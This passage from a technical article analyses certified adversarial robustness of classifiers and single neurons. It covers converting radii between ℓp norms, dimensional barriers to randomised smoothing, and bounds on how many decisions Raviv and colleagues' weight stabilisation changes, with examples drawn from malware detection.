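Stabilising the trained neuron for a given norm increases its average distance in that norm, from 1.042 to 1.875 in ℓ1, from 0.867 to 0.962 in ℓ2, and from 0.446 to 1 in ℓ∞. However, stabilising for ℓ1 lowers the average distance in both other norms, and stabilising for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ lowers it in ℓ1. Choosing the wrong norm can therefore make the neuron easier to attack. The trained weights are optimal for an intermediate norm, p ≈ 1.56, because 7^0.56 is about 3.

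In the ℓ2 column, the neuron stabilised for ℓ∞ has a higher average than the one stabilised for ℓ2. This is possible because stabilisation maximises the signed average, which is higher for the neuron stabilised for ℓ2 (0.910 against 0.875). All three stabilised neurons change some decisions, so part of each increase in the table comes from inputs on the wrong side of the new boundary.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

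A certified radius in one norm always implies some radius in the others. For a change δ to d entries, and p smaller than r,

‖δ‖_r ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/r) ‖δ‖_r.

A radius in ℓr also holds unchanged in ℓp, by the left-hand inequality. Converting a radius from ℓp to ℓr requires dividing it by d^(1/p − 1/r), because a change that is small in every entry can still add up to a large total. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The table shows what a certified radius of 1 guarantees.

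| Certified radius of 1 in | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a common target for such images, therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is little more than two of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers often test against ℓ∞ changes of up to eight steps, or 8/255, and covering all of those would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 leaves the radius unchanged, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, well below the 0.5 target.

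*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) uses the same inequality to extend a guarantee for networks with random weights from the ℓ1 norm to every ℓp norm.

The conversion assumes nothing about the classifier, so it must use the worst-case loss. For a single neuron, the ℓ∞ distance is exactly the ℓ2 distance times ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. This ratio is 1 when only one weight is non-zero and falls to its minimum of 1/√d when all the weights are equal in size. Stabilising for ℓ1 produces equal weights, so the resulting guarantees shrink the most when converted to ℓ∞. In the five-input example, the average distance falls from 1.875 in ℓ1 to 0.375 in ℓ∞, which is the worst-case factor of five.

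Some certificates for whole networks can be computed directly in the norm of interest. Brau and colleagues give one for general ℓp norms, which divides the score gap by 2^(1/q) times the network's Lipschitz constant. This requires the constant in the same norm, but the layers they describe control it in ℓ2.

### What flipping a feature costs

For features coded as ±1, flipping one feature changes its entry by 2. Flipping k features moves the input a distance of 2k in ℓ1, 2√k in ℓ2, and 2 in ℓ∞ for any k. For 25 flips, these distances are 50, 10 and 2. Erasing the same features, which sets their entries to 0, halves each distance.

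A certified radius of 9 guarantees that up to four flips cannot change the decision if the norm is ℓ1, and up to 20 if it is ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance doesn't depend on the number of flips, so a budget that permits one flip permits all of them. A budget of 1 is enough to erase every feature and turn any file into a list of zeros. If a classifier gives both decisions on binary inputs, all the inputs of at least one class must therefore lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 of the boundary. This makes ℓ∞ a poor measure of effort for an attacker who has to edit a malicious file feature by feature, and ℓ1 a natural one.

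### Barriers to large ℓ∞ certificates

For images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly, ℓ∞ is the standard choice, and large guarantees are hardest to get there. The best-understood obstacle concerns randomised smoothing, a method that can certify networks too large for exact proofs. It adds random noise to an input many times, lets the network classify each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each entry, and the two most frequent classes get the shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

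(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99 and 1 per cent, the radius is 1.16. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet photograph with 224 × 224 pixels it is 0.003, less than one brightness step.

Three papers from 2020 largely ruled out avoiding this division by choosing a better kind of noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any symmetric, continuous noise added independently to each entry. Its argument uses a classifier that adds up all the entries and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every entry by ε moves the total by εd, while the noise moves it by only about σ√d because independent errors partly cancel. An ε of about σ/√d can therefore be enough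 to overturn the vote. A smoothing guarantee must hold for any underlying classifier with the same vote shares, so it can never certify an ℓ∞ radius much larger than that.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99 per cent of the pixels. To cover changes of 8/255 whenever the top two vote shares differ by more than half, their bound requires root-mean-square noise per pixel value of at least 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of 0.61 hides most of a photograph. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives a partial answer from earlier work, that larger images can tolerate more noise. This helps if the extra pixels repeat information about the same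 object, but the required noise still grows with image size.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result. For methods that use only the probability of the winning class, it limits the radius of useful ℓ∞ certificates to a constant times 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. It also found that the shape of the noise matters a good deal in ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 59 per cent of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, against 39 per cent for the earlier Laplace noise. In ℓ∞, no shape can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.

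For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ℓ2 bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not force certificates to shrink as the dimension d grows. It too contains the factor 1/√d, but it multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. This radius grows like √d, so the two cancel.

These barriers limit what smoothing can prove, and the true distances may be much larger. For example, a classifier that copies the first of 3,072 binary features has an ℓ∞ distance of 1, according to the distance formula, which uses the weights. Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1 for every input, but converting that radius to ℓ∞ reduces it to 0.018. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more information about the underlying classifier than its vote shares, although the one algorithm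 they cite for this was about 100 times slower. Conversion from ℓ2 is still used, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art certified robustness in ℓ∞.

### Guarantees in several norms at once

An attacker need not respect the designer's choice of norm, so some researchers certify several norms together. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, showed that guarantees in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are worth more in combination than separately. For a single neuron, the distance formula explains why. Since ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁‖w‖_∞, the ℓ2 distance is at least the geometric mean of the other two:

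d₂ ≥ √(d₁ · d_∞).

The number of dimensions does not appear in the guarantee. If a flat boundary misses both the set of allowed ℓ1 changes and the set of allowed ℓ∞ changes, it also misses every line segment joining a point in one set to a point in the other. Together, these segments fill a region much larger than the two sets alone.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) applies this to an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For a flat boundary, the exact formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.614 (the paper prints 0.6178). For a CIFAR-10 image, converting each radius to ℓ2 separately and taking the larger result gives only 0.217.

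A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so its decision boundary is flat only within each region. Croce and Hein's guarantee applies as long as the two radii do not reach beyond the region around the input. They therefore trained networks to push both the decision boundary and the edges of these regions away from the training examples. On CIFAR-10 they required robustness to changes of up to 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞. The network classified 53 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy under all three kinds of change was provably at least 35.4 per cent. Attacks showed that it was at most 36.2 per cent, so the true value is known to within 0.8 percentage points. A network adversarially trained on all three norms had a higher accuracy under attack, 42.9 per cent, but the verifiers could not certify its robustness on any image.

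Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured how badly a guarantee in one norm transfers to others. Their method, CURE, trains on the worst input changes it can find in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and adds a penalty when the proved bounds on the network's outputs differ between the two norms. They call it the first framework of its kind, although Croce and Hein had certified several norms together five years earlier. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 as percentages of test images.

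| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ1 1.0 | Certified, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| For ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from the ℓ∞ network | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The zeros for the ℓ2 network are consistent with the conversion above, since an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only 0.009 in ℓ∞ and the test requires 0.031. Joint training raises the share certified in all three norms from 3.5 to at most 29.3 per cent, but clean accuracy is about 12 points lower than the ℓ∞ network's and 38 points lower than the ℓ2 network's. Training from scratch instead lowers the joint guarantee by three points and raises clean accuracy by nine.

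Researchers who rely on attacks instead of proofs test much larger changes. *S2O* (2026) evaluates CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ1 changes of up to 12, twelve times the size in Jiang and colleagues' certificates, and against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy figures are upper limits because a stronger attack in any of the three norms could lower them.

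## How many decisions does the recomputation change?

Stabilisation kept every decision of the three-input majority neuron, but it changes some decisions of the neuron with weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and threshold 0. That neuron's output matches its first input unless the other four all differ from it. Stabilising for ℓ1 makes the five weights equal, so the new output matches the majority of the inputs. The old and new neurons disagree when exactly three of the other four inputs differ from the first, which happens on 8 of the 32 input combinations, or 25 per cent. Stabilising for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ leaves so much weight on the first input that the output always matches it. The decision then changes only when all four other inputs differ from the first, which happens on 2 of the 32 combinations, or 6.25 per cent.

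The change can be much larger. Suppose a neuron has 961 inputs, with a weight of 1 on the first, 0.001 on each of the others, and a threshold of 0. The small weights add up to only 0.96, so the neuron's output always matches its first input. Stabilising it for ℓ1 produces a majority vote among all 961 inputs, which differs from the first input 48.7 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

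### The bound for ℓ1

Raviv and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of changed decisions. They divide the stabilised neuron's weighted sum by √n to get ℓ(x) = w*·x/√n. Since the weights are all +1 or −1, ℓ(x) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over uniform binary inputs, however many features there are. The threshold needs the same division, so μ = θ/√n, where θ is the trained threshold after scaling the largest weight to 1. The share of changed decisions is then at most

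(3/2) · (C₀/√n + √(C₀²/n + √(2/π)·γ)),

where C₀ ≈ 0.47 is a constant from probability theory.

The quantity γ is the new neuron's average distance minus its signed average distance, divided by √n. In symbols,

γ = α(μ) − (‖ĥ‖₁/√n − ĥ_∅μ),

where α(μ) is the average of |ℓ(x) − μ|. (The paper takes the absolute value of this difference, but the difference is never negative.) The two averages differ only because of inputs whose decisions change, so γ equals twice the share of changed decisions, times the average distance of the changed inputs from the new boundary, divided by √n. In the five-input example all eight changed inputs lie at distance 1, which gives γ = 2 × 0.25 × 1/√5 ≈ 0.224.

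The printed formula for α(μ) contains an error, which appears in both the preprint and the conference version:

α(μ) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ_i C(n, (n−i)/2) · |i√n − μ|, for i = −n, −n+2, …, n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The sum ℓ(x) has n terms of size 1/√n, so its possible values are i/√n, and the formula should contain i/√n instead of i√n. For five inputs and threshold 0, the corrected formula gives 0.839, while the printed one gives 4.19 and raises the bound to 287 per cent. The error does not affect the theorem, because the proof uses only the definition of α(μ) as an average.

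### Why the bound holds

A small γ could mean that few decisions changed, or that many changed but their inputs lie very close to the new boundary. If we knew how far the changed inputs were from that boundary, we could calculate their share directly from γ. Since we don't, the proof needs a limit on how many inputs can lie close to it.

The central limit theorem provides one, since a sum of many small independent terms approximately follows the normal distribution. The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a number on "approximately". For ℓ(x), the probability of landing in any given interval differs from the normal probability by at most 2C₀/√n. The normal curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), so an interval reaching a distance u to either side of μ has a normal probability of at most u√(2/π). The share of inputs with |ℓ(x) − μ| ≤ u is therefore at most

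η(u) = u√(2/π) + 2C₀/√n.

We choose u so that u·η(u) = γ. Suppose that more than (3/2)η(u) of the decisions changed. At most η(u) of the inputs lie within u of the boundary, so changed inputs further away than u must make up more than η(u)/2 of the total. Each changed input contributes twice its distance to γ, so these alone contribute more than 2u × η(u)/2 = u·η(u) = γ, which is a contradiction. The share of changed decisions is therefore at most (3/2)η(u). Solving the quadratic equation for u gives the formula in the theorem.

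The argument uses a single cut-off, which wastes information. Let D be the share of changed decisions. For every distance t, changed inputs further away than t make up at least D − η(t) of the total. Adding up these contributions over all t for which D − η(t) is positive gives γ ≥ (D − 2C₀/√n)² / √(2/π), and hence

D ≤ 2C₀/√n + √(√(2/π)·γ).

This limit is always lower than the published one, although it rests on the same two facts.

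### How informative the bound is

For the five-input neuron, the published bound is 102 per cent, which rules nothing out because it exceeds 100. The tighter version gives 84 per cent, while the true figure is 25 per cent. Five inputs are too few for a normal approximation to work well, but adding features helps only if γ is also small. For the 961-input neuron that copies one feature, the published bound is about 120 per cent.

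With threshold 0 and many features, α(0) is close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so γ is small only if the absolute values of the Chow parameters add up to nearly 0.8√n. That is the total for a majority vote, the highest possible for a Boolean function. In effect, the bound is useful only for neurons that already behave much like an equal vote. With 961 features, guaranteeing that at most 10 per cent of decisions change requires a γ of about 0.003, which means the total must be within 0.4 per cent of the maximum.

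Even at γ = 0, the published bound is 3C₀/√n, or 1.41/√n with C₀ = 0.47. This is 12 per cent for the 135 features of PDFRate, another malware data set in the 2021 experiments, and 4.5 per cent for the 961 features of Hidost. The constant 0.47 covers sums of identically distributed terms of any kind, but the ℓ1 case involves only terms of ±1/√n. Hipp and Mattner proved in 2007 that 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 is enough for such symmetric two-valued terms (cited in Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev, 2018, *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*). With this constant, the bound at γ = 0 falls slightly to 1.20/√n, or 10.3 per cent for PDFRate and 3.9 per cent for Hidost.

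That constant cannot be lowered much. *The asymptotic Berry-Esseen constant for intervals* (Dinev and Mattner, 2011) showed that as n grows, the best constant for intervals approaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, exactly twice 0.399, and that symmetric two-valued terms attain this limit. Progress on the general constant would not change the ℓ1 result. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proved that the conjectured value of 0.4097 holds for sums of at least about 2·exp(10¹⁷) terms, but the best value known for every n is still 0.469.

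Part of the floor comes from decisions that actually change. When n is even and the threshold is 0, a fraction of about 0.8/√n of the inputs have equal numbers of votes on each side. These inputs lie exactly on the new boundary, so changing their decisions adds nothing to γ. For example, stabilising the neuron with weights (2, 1, 1, 1) puts 6 of its 16 inputs on the boundary. If the new neuron outputs +1 for a tie, it changes the decision on 3 of them, or 19 per cent of all inputs, even though γ = 0.

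When n is odd and the threshold is 0, every input is at least 1 from the new boundary in ℓ1 distance. The definition of γ then gives a simpler bound, D ≤ γ√n/2. This bound is exact for the five-input neuron, where it gives 25 per cent. For 961 features with γ = 0.003, it gives 4.7 per cent instead of 10.

Anyone who has both neurons can also measure how often they disagree by running them on random binary inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 inputs are enough to estimate this frequency to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the number of features. This is easier than estimating γ and more accurate than the bound. The theorem is more useful for explaining which neurons can survive stabilisation than for checking a particular one.

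### Choosing a different threshold

Stabilisation keeps the trained threshold because the average distance would otherwise have no upper limit. Raviv and colleagues note that a designer may still choose another threshold afterwards, and that the theorem bounds how many decisions change for each choice. They describe the choice as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and threshold 2 outputs +1 only when all five inputs are +1. It gets the same stabilised weights as the five-input neuron above, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the two neurons have the same average distance at any given threshold.

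| New threshold | Average ℓ1 distance | Changed decisions, (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Changed decisions, (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 25% | 47% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 4.06 | 47% | 0% |
| 6 | 6.00 | 50% | 3% |

Moving the threshold away from zero never reduces the average distance of a neuron with weights of ±1. For the first neuron, each step in the table reduces agreement, and at a threshold of 6 the new neuron outputs −1 for every input. Raviv and colleagues describe this trade-off between distance and agreement.

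With its trained threshold of 2, the second neuron's average distance rises from 2.04 to 2.50, but 16 per cent of its decisions change, because with the larger weights four positive inputs are enough to reach a threshold that used to require five. A threshold of 4 restores every original decision and raises the average distance to 4.06. The guarantee that the average distance will not fall covers the trained threshold, which may not be the best choice. Checking the alternatives takes little computation, because the weighted sum has only n + 1 possible values and so, apart from ties, there are only n + 2 different sets of decisions to compare.

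### Other norms

For norms with p between 1 and infinity, the stabilised weights generally differ in size, and the binomial formula for α(μ) no longer applies. Raviv and colleagues replace α(μ) with the corresponding average for a normal distribution and add an allowance for the error. The bound becomes

(3/2) · (C₀ε + √(C₀²ε² + √(2/π)·(γ + ρε))),

where ε is the largest new weight divided by the weights' Euclidean length. It measures how far one feature dominates, and it is never smaller than 1/√n. The value 0.47 for C₀ comes from work on identically distributed terms, so unequal weights strictly need a larger constant, but ρ matters far more.

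The constant ρ is about 52.8 and comes from a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem, with a constant of 21.82, that also controls the tails of the distribution. Even with γ = 0 and equal weights, the bound drops below 100 per cent only above roughly 9,200 features, and below 10 per cent only above about 90 million. For Hidost's 961 features, it cannot be lower than 177 per cent. The theorem establishes that the disagreement goes to zero as γ and ε do, but for networks of the size in the 2021 experiments its bound is too loose to be useful, and sampling is the only practical check.

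### Origins in the theory of halfspaces

Raviv and colleagues adapted their proof from work on halfspaces, the functions that a single threshold neuron computes. In *Testing Halfspaces*, Matulef, O'Donnell and colleagues (2009) showed how to test whether an unknown Boolean function is a halfspace, or close to one, by querying it on chosen inputs. The number of queries their test needs depends only on the permitted error, whereas learning a halfspace takes a number that grows in proportion to n.

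It relies on a relationship between the function's average decision and the sum of its squared Chow parameters. For a halfspace with no dominant feature, the average decision approximately determines the sum. If the threshold and the average decision are both 0, the sum is close to 2/π, the square of the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. They also proved the converse. If every Chow parameter is at most τ in absolute value and their squares add up to within γ of 2/π, then the function agrees with sign(ĥ·x) on all but a fraction of order √(γ + τ) of the inputs. The weights ĥ are the Chow parameters, which are also the ℓ2-stabilised weights up to a common factor. Like the proof above, this one compares two averages and then bounds how many inputs lie near the boundary. For ℓ1, Raviv and colleagues replaced the Chow parameters with their signs and worked out explicit constants.

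Having no dominant feature is sufficient for close agreement but not necessary. In the five-input example, the first Chow parameter is 7/8 and the squared parameters add up to 0.83, well above 2/π ≈ 0.64, yet ℓ2 stabilisation changes only 6.25 per cent of the decisions.

O'Donnell and Servedio (2011), in *The Chow Parameters Problem*, dealt with dominant features separately. Engineers in the early 1960s had tried using Chow parameters as weights, but had no theorem showing how well this worked. O'Donnell and Servedio proved that any halfspace has a close approximation that uses the original halfspace's Chow parameters as weights for all but a limited number of features. The exceptions are the features with the largest weights, and their number depends on the permitted disagreement, not on n. This suggests a variant of ℓ2 stabilisation that sets the few most influential weights separately.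 Raviv and colleagues do not explore this variant.

The same paper uses Plancherel's identity to give a lower bound on disagreement. The fraction of inputs on which two Boolean functions differ is at least a quarter of the squared Euclidean distance between their Chow parameters, which here include the average decision. The five-input neuron's Chow parameters are (7, 1, 1, 1, 1)/8 before ℓ1 stabilisation and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3)/8 afterwards. The squared distance is 0.5, so stabilisation changes at least 12.5 per cent of the decisions.

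Researchers are still studying halfspace testing. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) includes a test for functions that are positive on only a small share of inputs. The number of samples the test uses grows like √n.

### A changed neuron and a less accurate network

Raviv and colleagues define a neuron's loss of accuracy as the share of its decisions that change. They compare its decisions with those of the old neuron, not with the correct class of the input. A neuron inside a network produces an output for later layers and has no correct answers of its own.

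When a neuron's decision changes, the network's classification may stay the same because other neurons outweigh it. The change may even correct a mistake. Raviv and colleagues note that a network's accuracy need not fall steadily as they stabilise more neurons, and their selection procedure has to allow for steps at which accuracy rises.

Conversely, a network can change its classification even when every neuron's decision stays the same, because most neurons pass on a graded output instead of ±1. In the three-input majority neuron, stabilisation raised the weighted sum for the input (−1, 1, 1) from 0.1 to 1. The decision is the same, but a logistic neuron, which converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1, now outputs 0.73 instead of 0.52, and a ReLU neuron's output grows tenfold. Later layers were trained on the old values, so they may classify the input differently.

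If the first layer outputs only ±1, the network's classification can change only where at least one neuron's output in that layer changes, so adding the bounds for single neurons gives a bound on the share of classifications that change. The published bound is at least 4.5 per cent per neuron for 961 features, so the sum passes 100 per cent at 22 neurons. The bound also applies only to uniform binary inputs, while a malware detector's accuracy depends on real files. Raviv and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of their stabilised networks on data instead of deriving it from the theorem.

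## What must be true of the inputs and the attacker?

Stabilisation is guaranteed not to lower the average distance when inputs are drawn uniformly from all combinations of +1 and −1. Real files are not spread evenly over those combinations, and some changes are harder for real attackers to make than others.

### Features that are not independent coin flips

Under the uniform distribution, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, stabilisation raised the three-input majority neuron's average distance to the boundary from 1.05 to 1.5. But it moved the input (1, 1, −1) closer, from 1.1 to 1, so the average falls if enough of the data look like that input. Suppose the features are independent and each matches its value in (1, 1, −1) with probability p. Stabilisation then changes the average distance by 2.2p(1 − p) − 0.1, which is negative once p exceeds about 95 per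 cent.

Malware features can be more lopsided than that. Each Hidost feature records whether a PDF file contains a particular path through its internal tree of objects. Under the instructions for the Hidost software (Srndic, 2014), every path that occurs in at least 1,000 files is kept. In the collection of 658,763 files that Raviv and colleagues used, a path found in only 1,000 files would be absent from 99.8 per cent of them.

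Even if each feature is +1 exactly half the time, dependence between features can cause the same problem. Suppose half the data are (1, 1, −1) and the other half are (−1, −1, 1), so that any one feature determines the other two. Stabilisation reduces the distance for both inputs from 1.1 to 1, so the average falls again.

### The best weights for other distributions

Raviv and colleagues leave non-uniform binary inputs to future work, which they expect to need new tools, including a check that Plancherel's identity still holds. In *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, Heidari and Khardon (2025) describe a form in which it does. For independent features, they subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation before multiplying features together. For dependent features, they use a Bayesian network, which specifies each feature's probabilities given the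 values of certain other features, its parents. They then subtract each feature's mean given its parents' values and divide by the corresponding standard deviation. This works for any distribution, but a function of a few features may then have non-zero coefficients on products involving other features.

The best weights can be found without any of this, because the signed average distance is linear in v. For any distribution D, it equals c·v − E_D[h]μ, where c_i = E_D[x_i h(x)]. The best ℓ1 weights are sign(c_i). Both inequalities in the earlier proof hold with averages over D, so using these weights cannot reduce the average distance over D. But c_i may not have the same sign as the trained weight w_i, so the designer needs sample data to estimate c_i. The data do not need labels, because h(x) is the neuron's own decision.

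The resulting weights can be worse in other ways. We can write

c_i = Cov(x_i, h) + E[x_i]E[h],

where the covariance Cov(x_i, h) measures how the feature and the decision vary together. For independent features, the covariance never has the opposite sign to w_i, but the second term can outweigh it. In the example with p = 98 per cent, the third feature is nearly always −1 and the decision is nearly always +1, so c₃ is about −0.88 even though w₃ is 0.5. The best weights are then (1, 1, −1). The third feature now counts in reverse, because a negative weight on a feature that is almost always −1 acts like a lower threshold.

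For independent features, we can avoid this reversal by fixing the difference between the threshold θ and the average weighted sum, rather than θ itself. The best ℓ1 weights then keep their original signs, the new threshold is θ + (w* − w)·E[x], and the same proof shows that the average distance cannot fall. This adjustment requires only the features' means. The table compares the options for the majority neuron.

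| Distribution of inputs | Trained: (1, 0.6, 0.5) | Stabilised: (1, 1, 1) | Stabilised, threshold moved | Third sign reversed: (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Independent, usual value 98% of the time | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 2.88 |
| Half (1, 1, −1), half (−1, −1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Moving the threshold does not help in the last row, where the features are dependent and the covariance itself is negative. Reversing the third sign gives by far the highest averages for the two non-uniform distributions, but it changes the decision on four of the eight possible inputs. Few or none of those inputs occur in the data, so the designer would not notice the changes until unusual files arrived.

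The bound on changed decisions relies on the central limit theorem for independent ±1 features, so it does not extend as easily to other distributions. For other inputs, the designer has to count the changed decisions on data.

### Making the features uniform

In security applications, the designer often chooses which features to extract from a file, so Raviv and colleagues suggest a way to make the features uniform. The designer starts with n real-valued measurements that are jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted sum of them is normally distributed. The designer then computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair varies together, and uses it to rotate the measurements into n uncorrelated ones. Each new measurement is replaced by +1 if it is at least its mean and by −1 otherwise.

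This works exactly for jointly Gaussian measurements, because uncorrelated ones are also independent and each is above its mean half the time. However, the printed procedure computes the covariance matrix as E[XᵀX], which is correct only if every measurement has mean zero, so the designer must subtract the means first. Otherwise, two independent measurements with means of 1 and variances of 1 and 4 would have a correlation of about 0.38 in magnitude after the rotation.

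Both steps can fail for other distributions. A standard normal variable and its square are uncorrelated, although the first completely determines the second. A skewed measurement need not be above its mean half the time. For an exponential distribution, the share is 37 per cent. Using the median as the cut-off would fix only the second problem. Raviv and colleagues mention binarising features for their experiments, but not decorrelating them. They argue instead that stabilisation worked on several real data sets despite the assumption of uniformity.

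Rotation also lets a single edit to a file flip many bits, because each new measurement combines many original ones. Suppose there are 100 new measurements with standard deviation 1, and each is a sum of all 100 original measurements with coefficients of ±0.1. Raising one original measurement by 10 shifts every new one by 1 and flips about 34 of the 100 bits on average. The ℓ1 distance changes by 68, but the attacker has altered only one quantity, such as the number of times a keyword appears. A large average distance in the new features may therefore give little protection.

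A single edit can change several features even without rotation. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) uses the term "side-effect features" for features that change only because the altered program must still meet practical constraints, such as working properly. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that there is no general way to convert a list of altered features back into a program. This makes some changes impossible for an attacker, so counting altered features can overestimate or underestimate the difficulty of an attack.

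### Gaussian inputs

As noted earlier, the remark by Raviv and colleagues that every neuron is already stabilised for Gaussian inputs holds only in ℓ2. It rests on a result of Matulef and colleagues for standard Gaussian inputs, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights have Euclidean length 1, then

E[x_i h(x)] = 2φ(θ)w_i,

where φ is the standard normal density.

With threshold 0, the weighted sum is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖₂, so the average ℓp distance is

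√(2/π) · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖_q.

In ℓ2 the average distance on Gaussian inputs is about 0.80, whatever the neuron's weights. In ℓ1 it ranges from 0.80, when only one weight is non-zero, to 0.80√n, when all the weights are equal in size. Stabilising the neuron with weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) for ℓ1 raises its average distance from 1.01 to 1.38. The remark also holds only if the inputs are independent and have equal variances. For example, if two independent Gaussian features have variances 1 and 4, the best ℓ2 weights for a neuron with weights (1, 1) and threshold 0 are in the ratio 1:4.

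Binary inputs have gaps between them, so a boundary can move without changing any decisions. For example, the weights (1, 0.6, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1) always give the same decision on binary inputs. Gaussian inputs leave no gaps, so the two neurons disagree whenever an input falls between their planes. The angle between the planes is about 17 degrees, so the neurons disagree about 17/180 of the time, or 9.5 per cent.

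### Features that never affect the decision

Even for uniform inputs, copying the signs of the trained weights can change decisions needlessly if some features have no influence on the decision, as with the weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) earlier. The proof by Raviv and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the neuron's decision depends on every input.

In *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices*, Bennett, De and colleagues (2020) describe a real voting system in which one member had no influence. Under the European Economic Community's 1957 rules, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg could never turn 11 votes into the 12 needed.

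We can treat this system as a neuron with six inputs and stabilise it. The shortcut gives all six countries equal weight and passes any proposal with at least four votes in favour. This changes the outcome for 10 of the 64 possible votes, or 15.6 per cent. If we instead give Luxembourg a weight of zero, to match its Chow parameter, only 2 of the 64 outcomes change. The average distance rises from 1.97 to 2.34 with the shortcut and to 2.19 with Luxembourg's weight at zero. Both versions have the same signed average, so the shortcut's extra 0.15 comes entirely from changed decisions.

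Identifying such features exactly is difficult because computing Chow parameters is #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. But sampling can show that a feature's influence is small. If flipping the feature changes none of the decisions on 46,000 random inputs, its influence is below 0.01 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The designer could then set its weight to zero with little effect on the signed average.

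### What the attacker can change

Measuring attacks in ℓ1 assumes that an attacker wants to make few changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) rejects this assumption for malware. A malicious program only has to keep working, so its author can add as much useless material as they like, whereas an altered photograph must still look right to a person.

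They therefore limit the kinds of changes an attacker can make instead of the size of those changes. Suppose an attacker can increase every feature but not decrease any, and that increasing a feature never lowers the detector's malware score. Then no sequence of changes can make a detected file look harmless. They chose 40 features that are hard to decrease without the source code, such as the number of sections in a file. Features that measure proportions do not qualify, because adding other material lowers them.

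A single neuron meets the condition on the score if none of its weights is negative. Stabilisation for ℓ1 keeps the signs of the trained weights, so it preserves this protection. Reversing a sign to suit a particular distribution, as in (1, 1, −1), would remove it.

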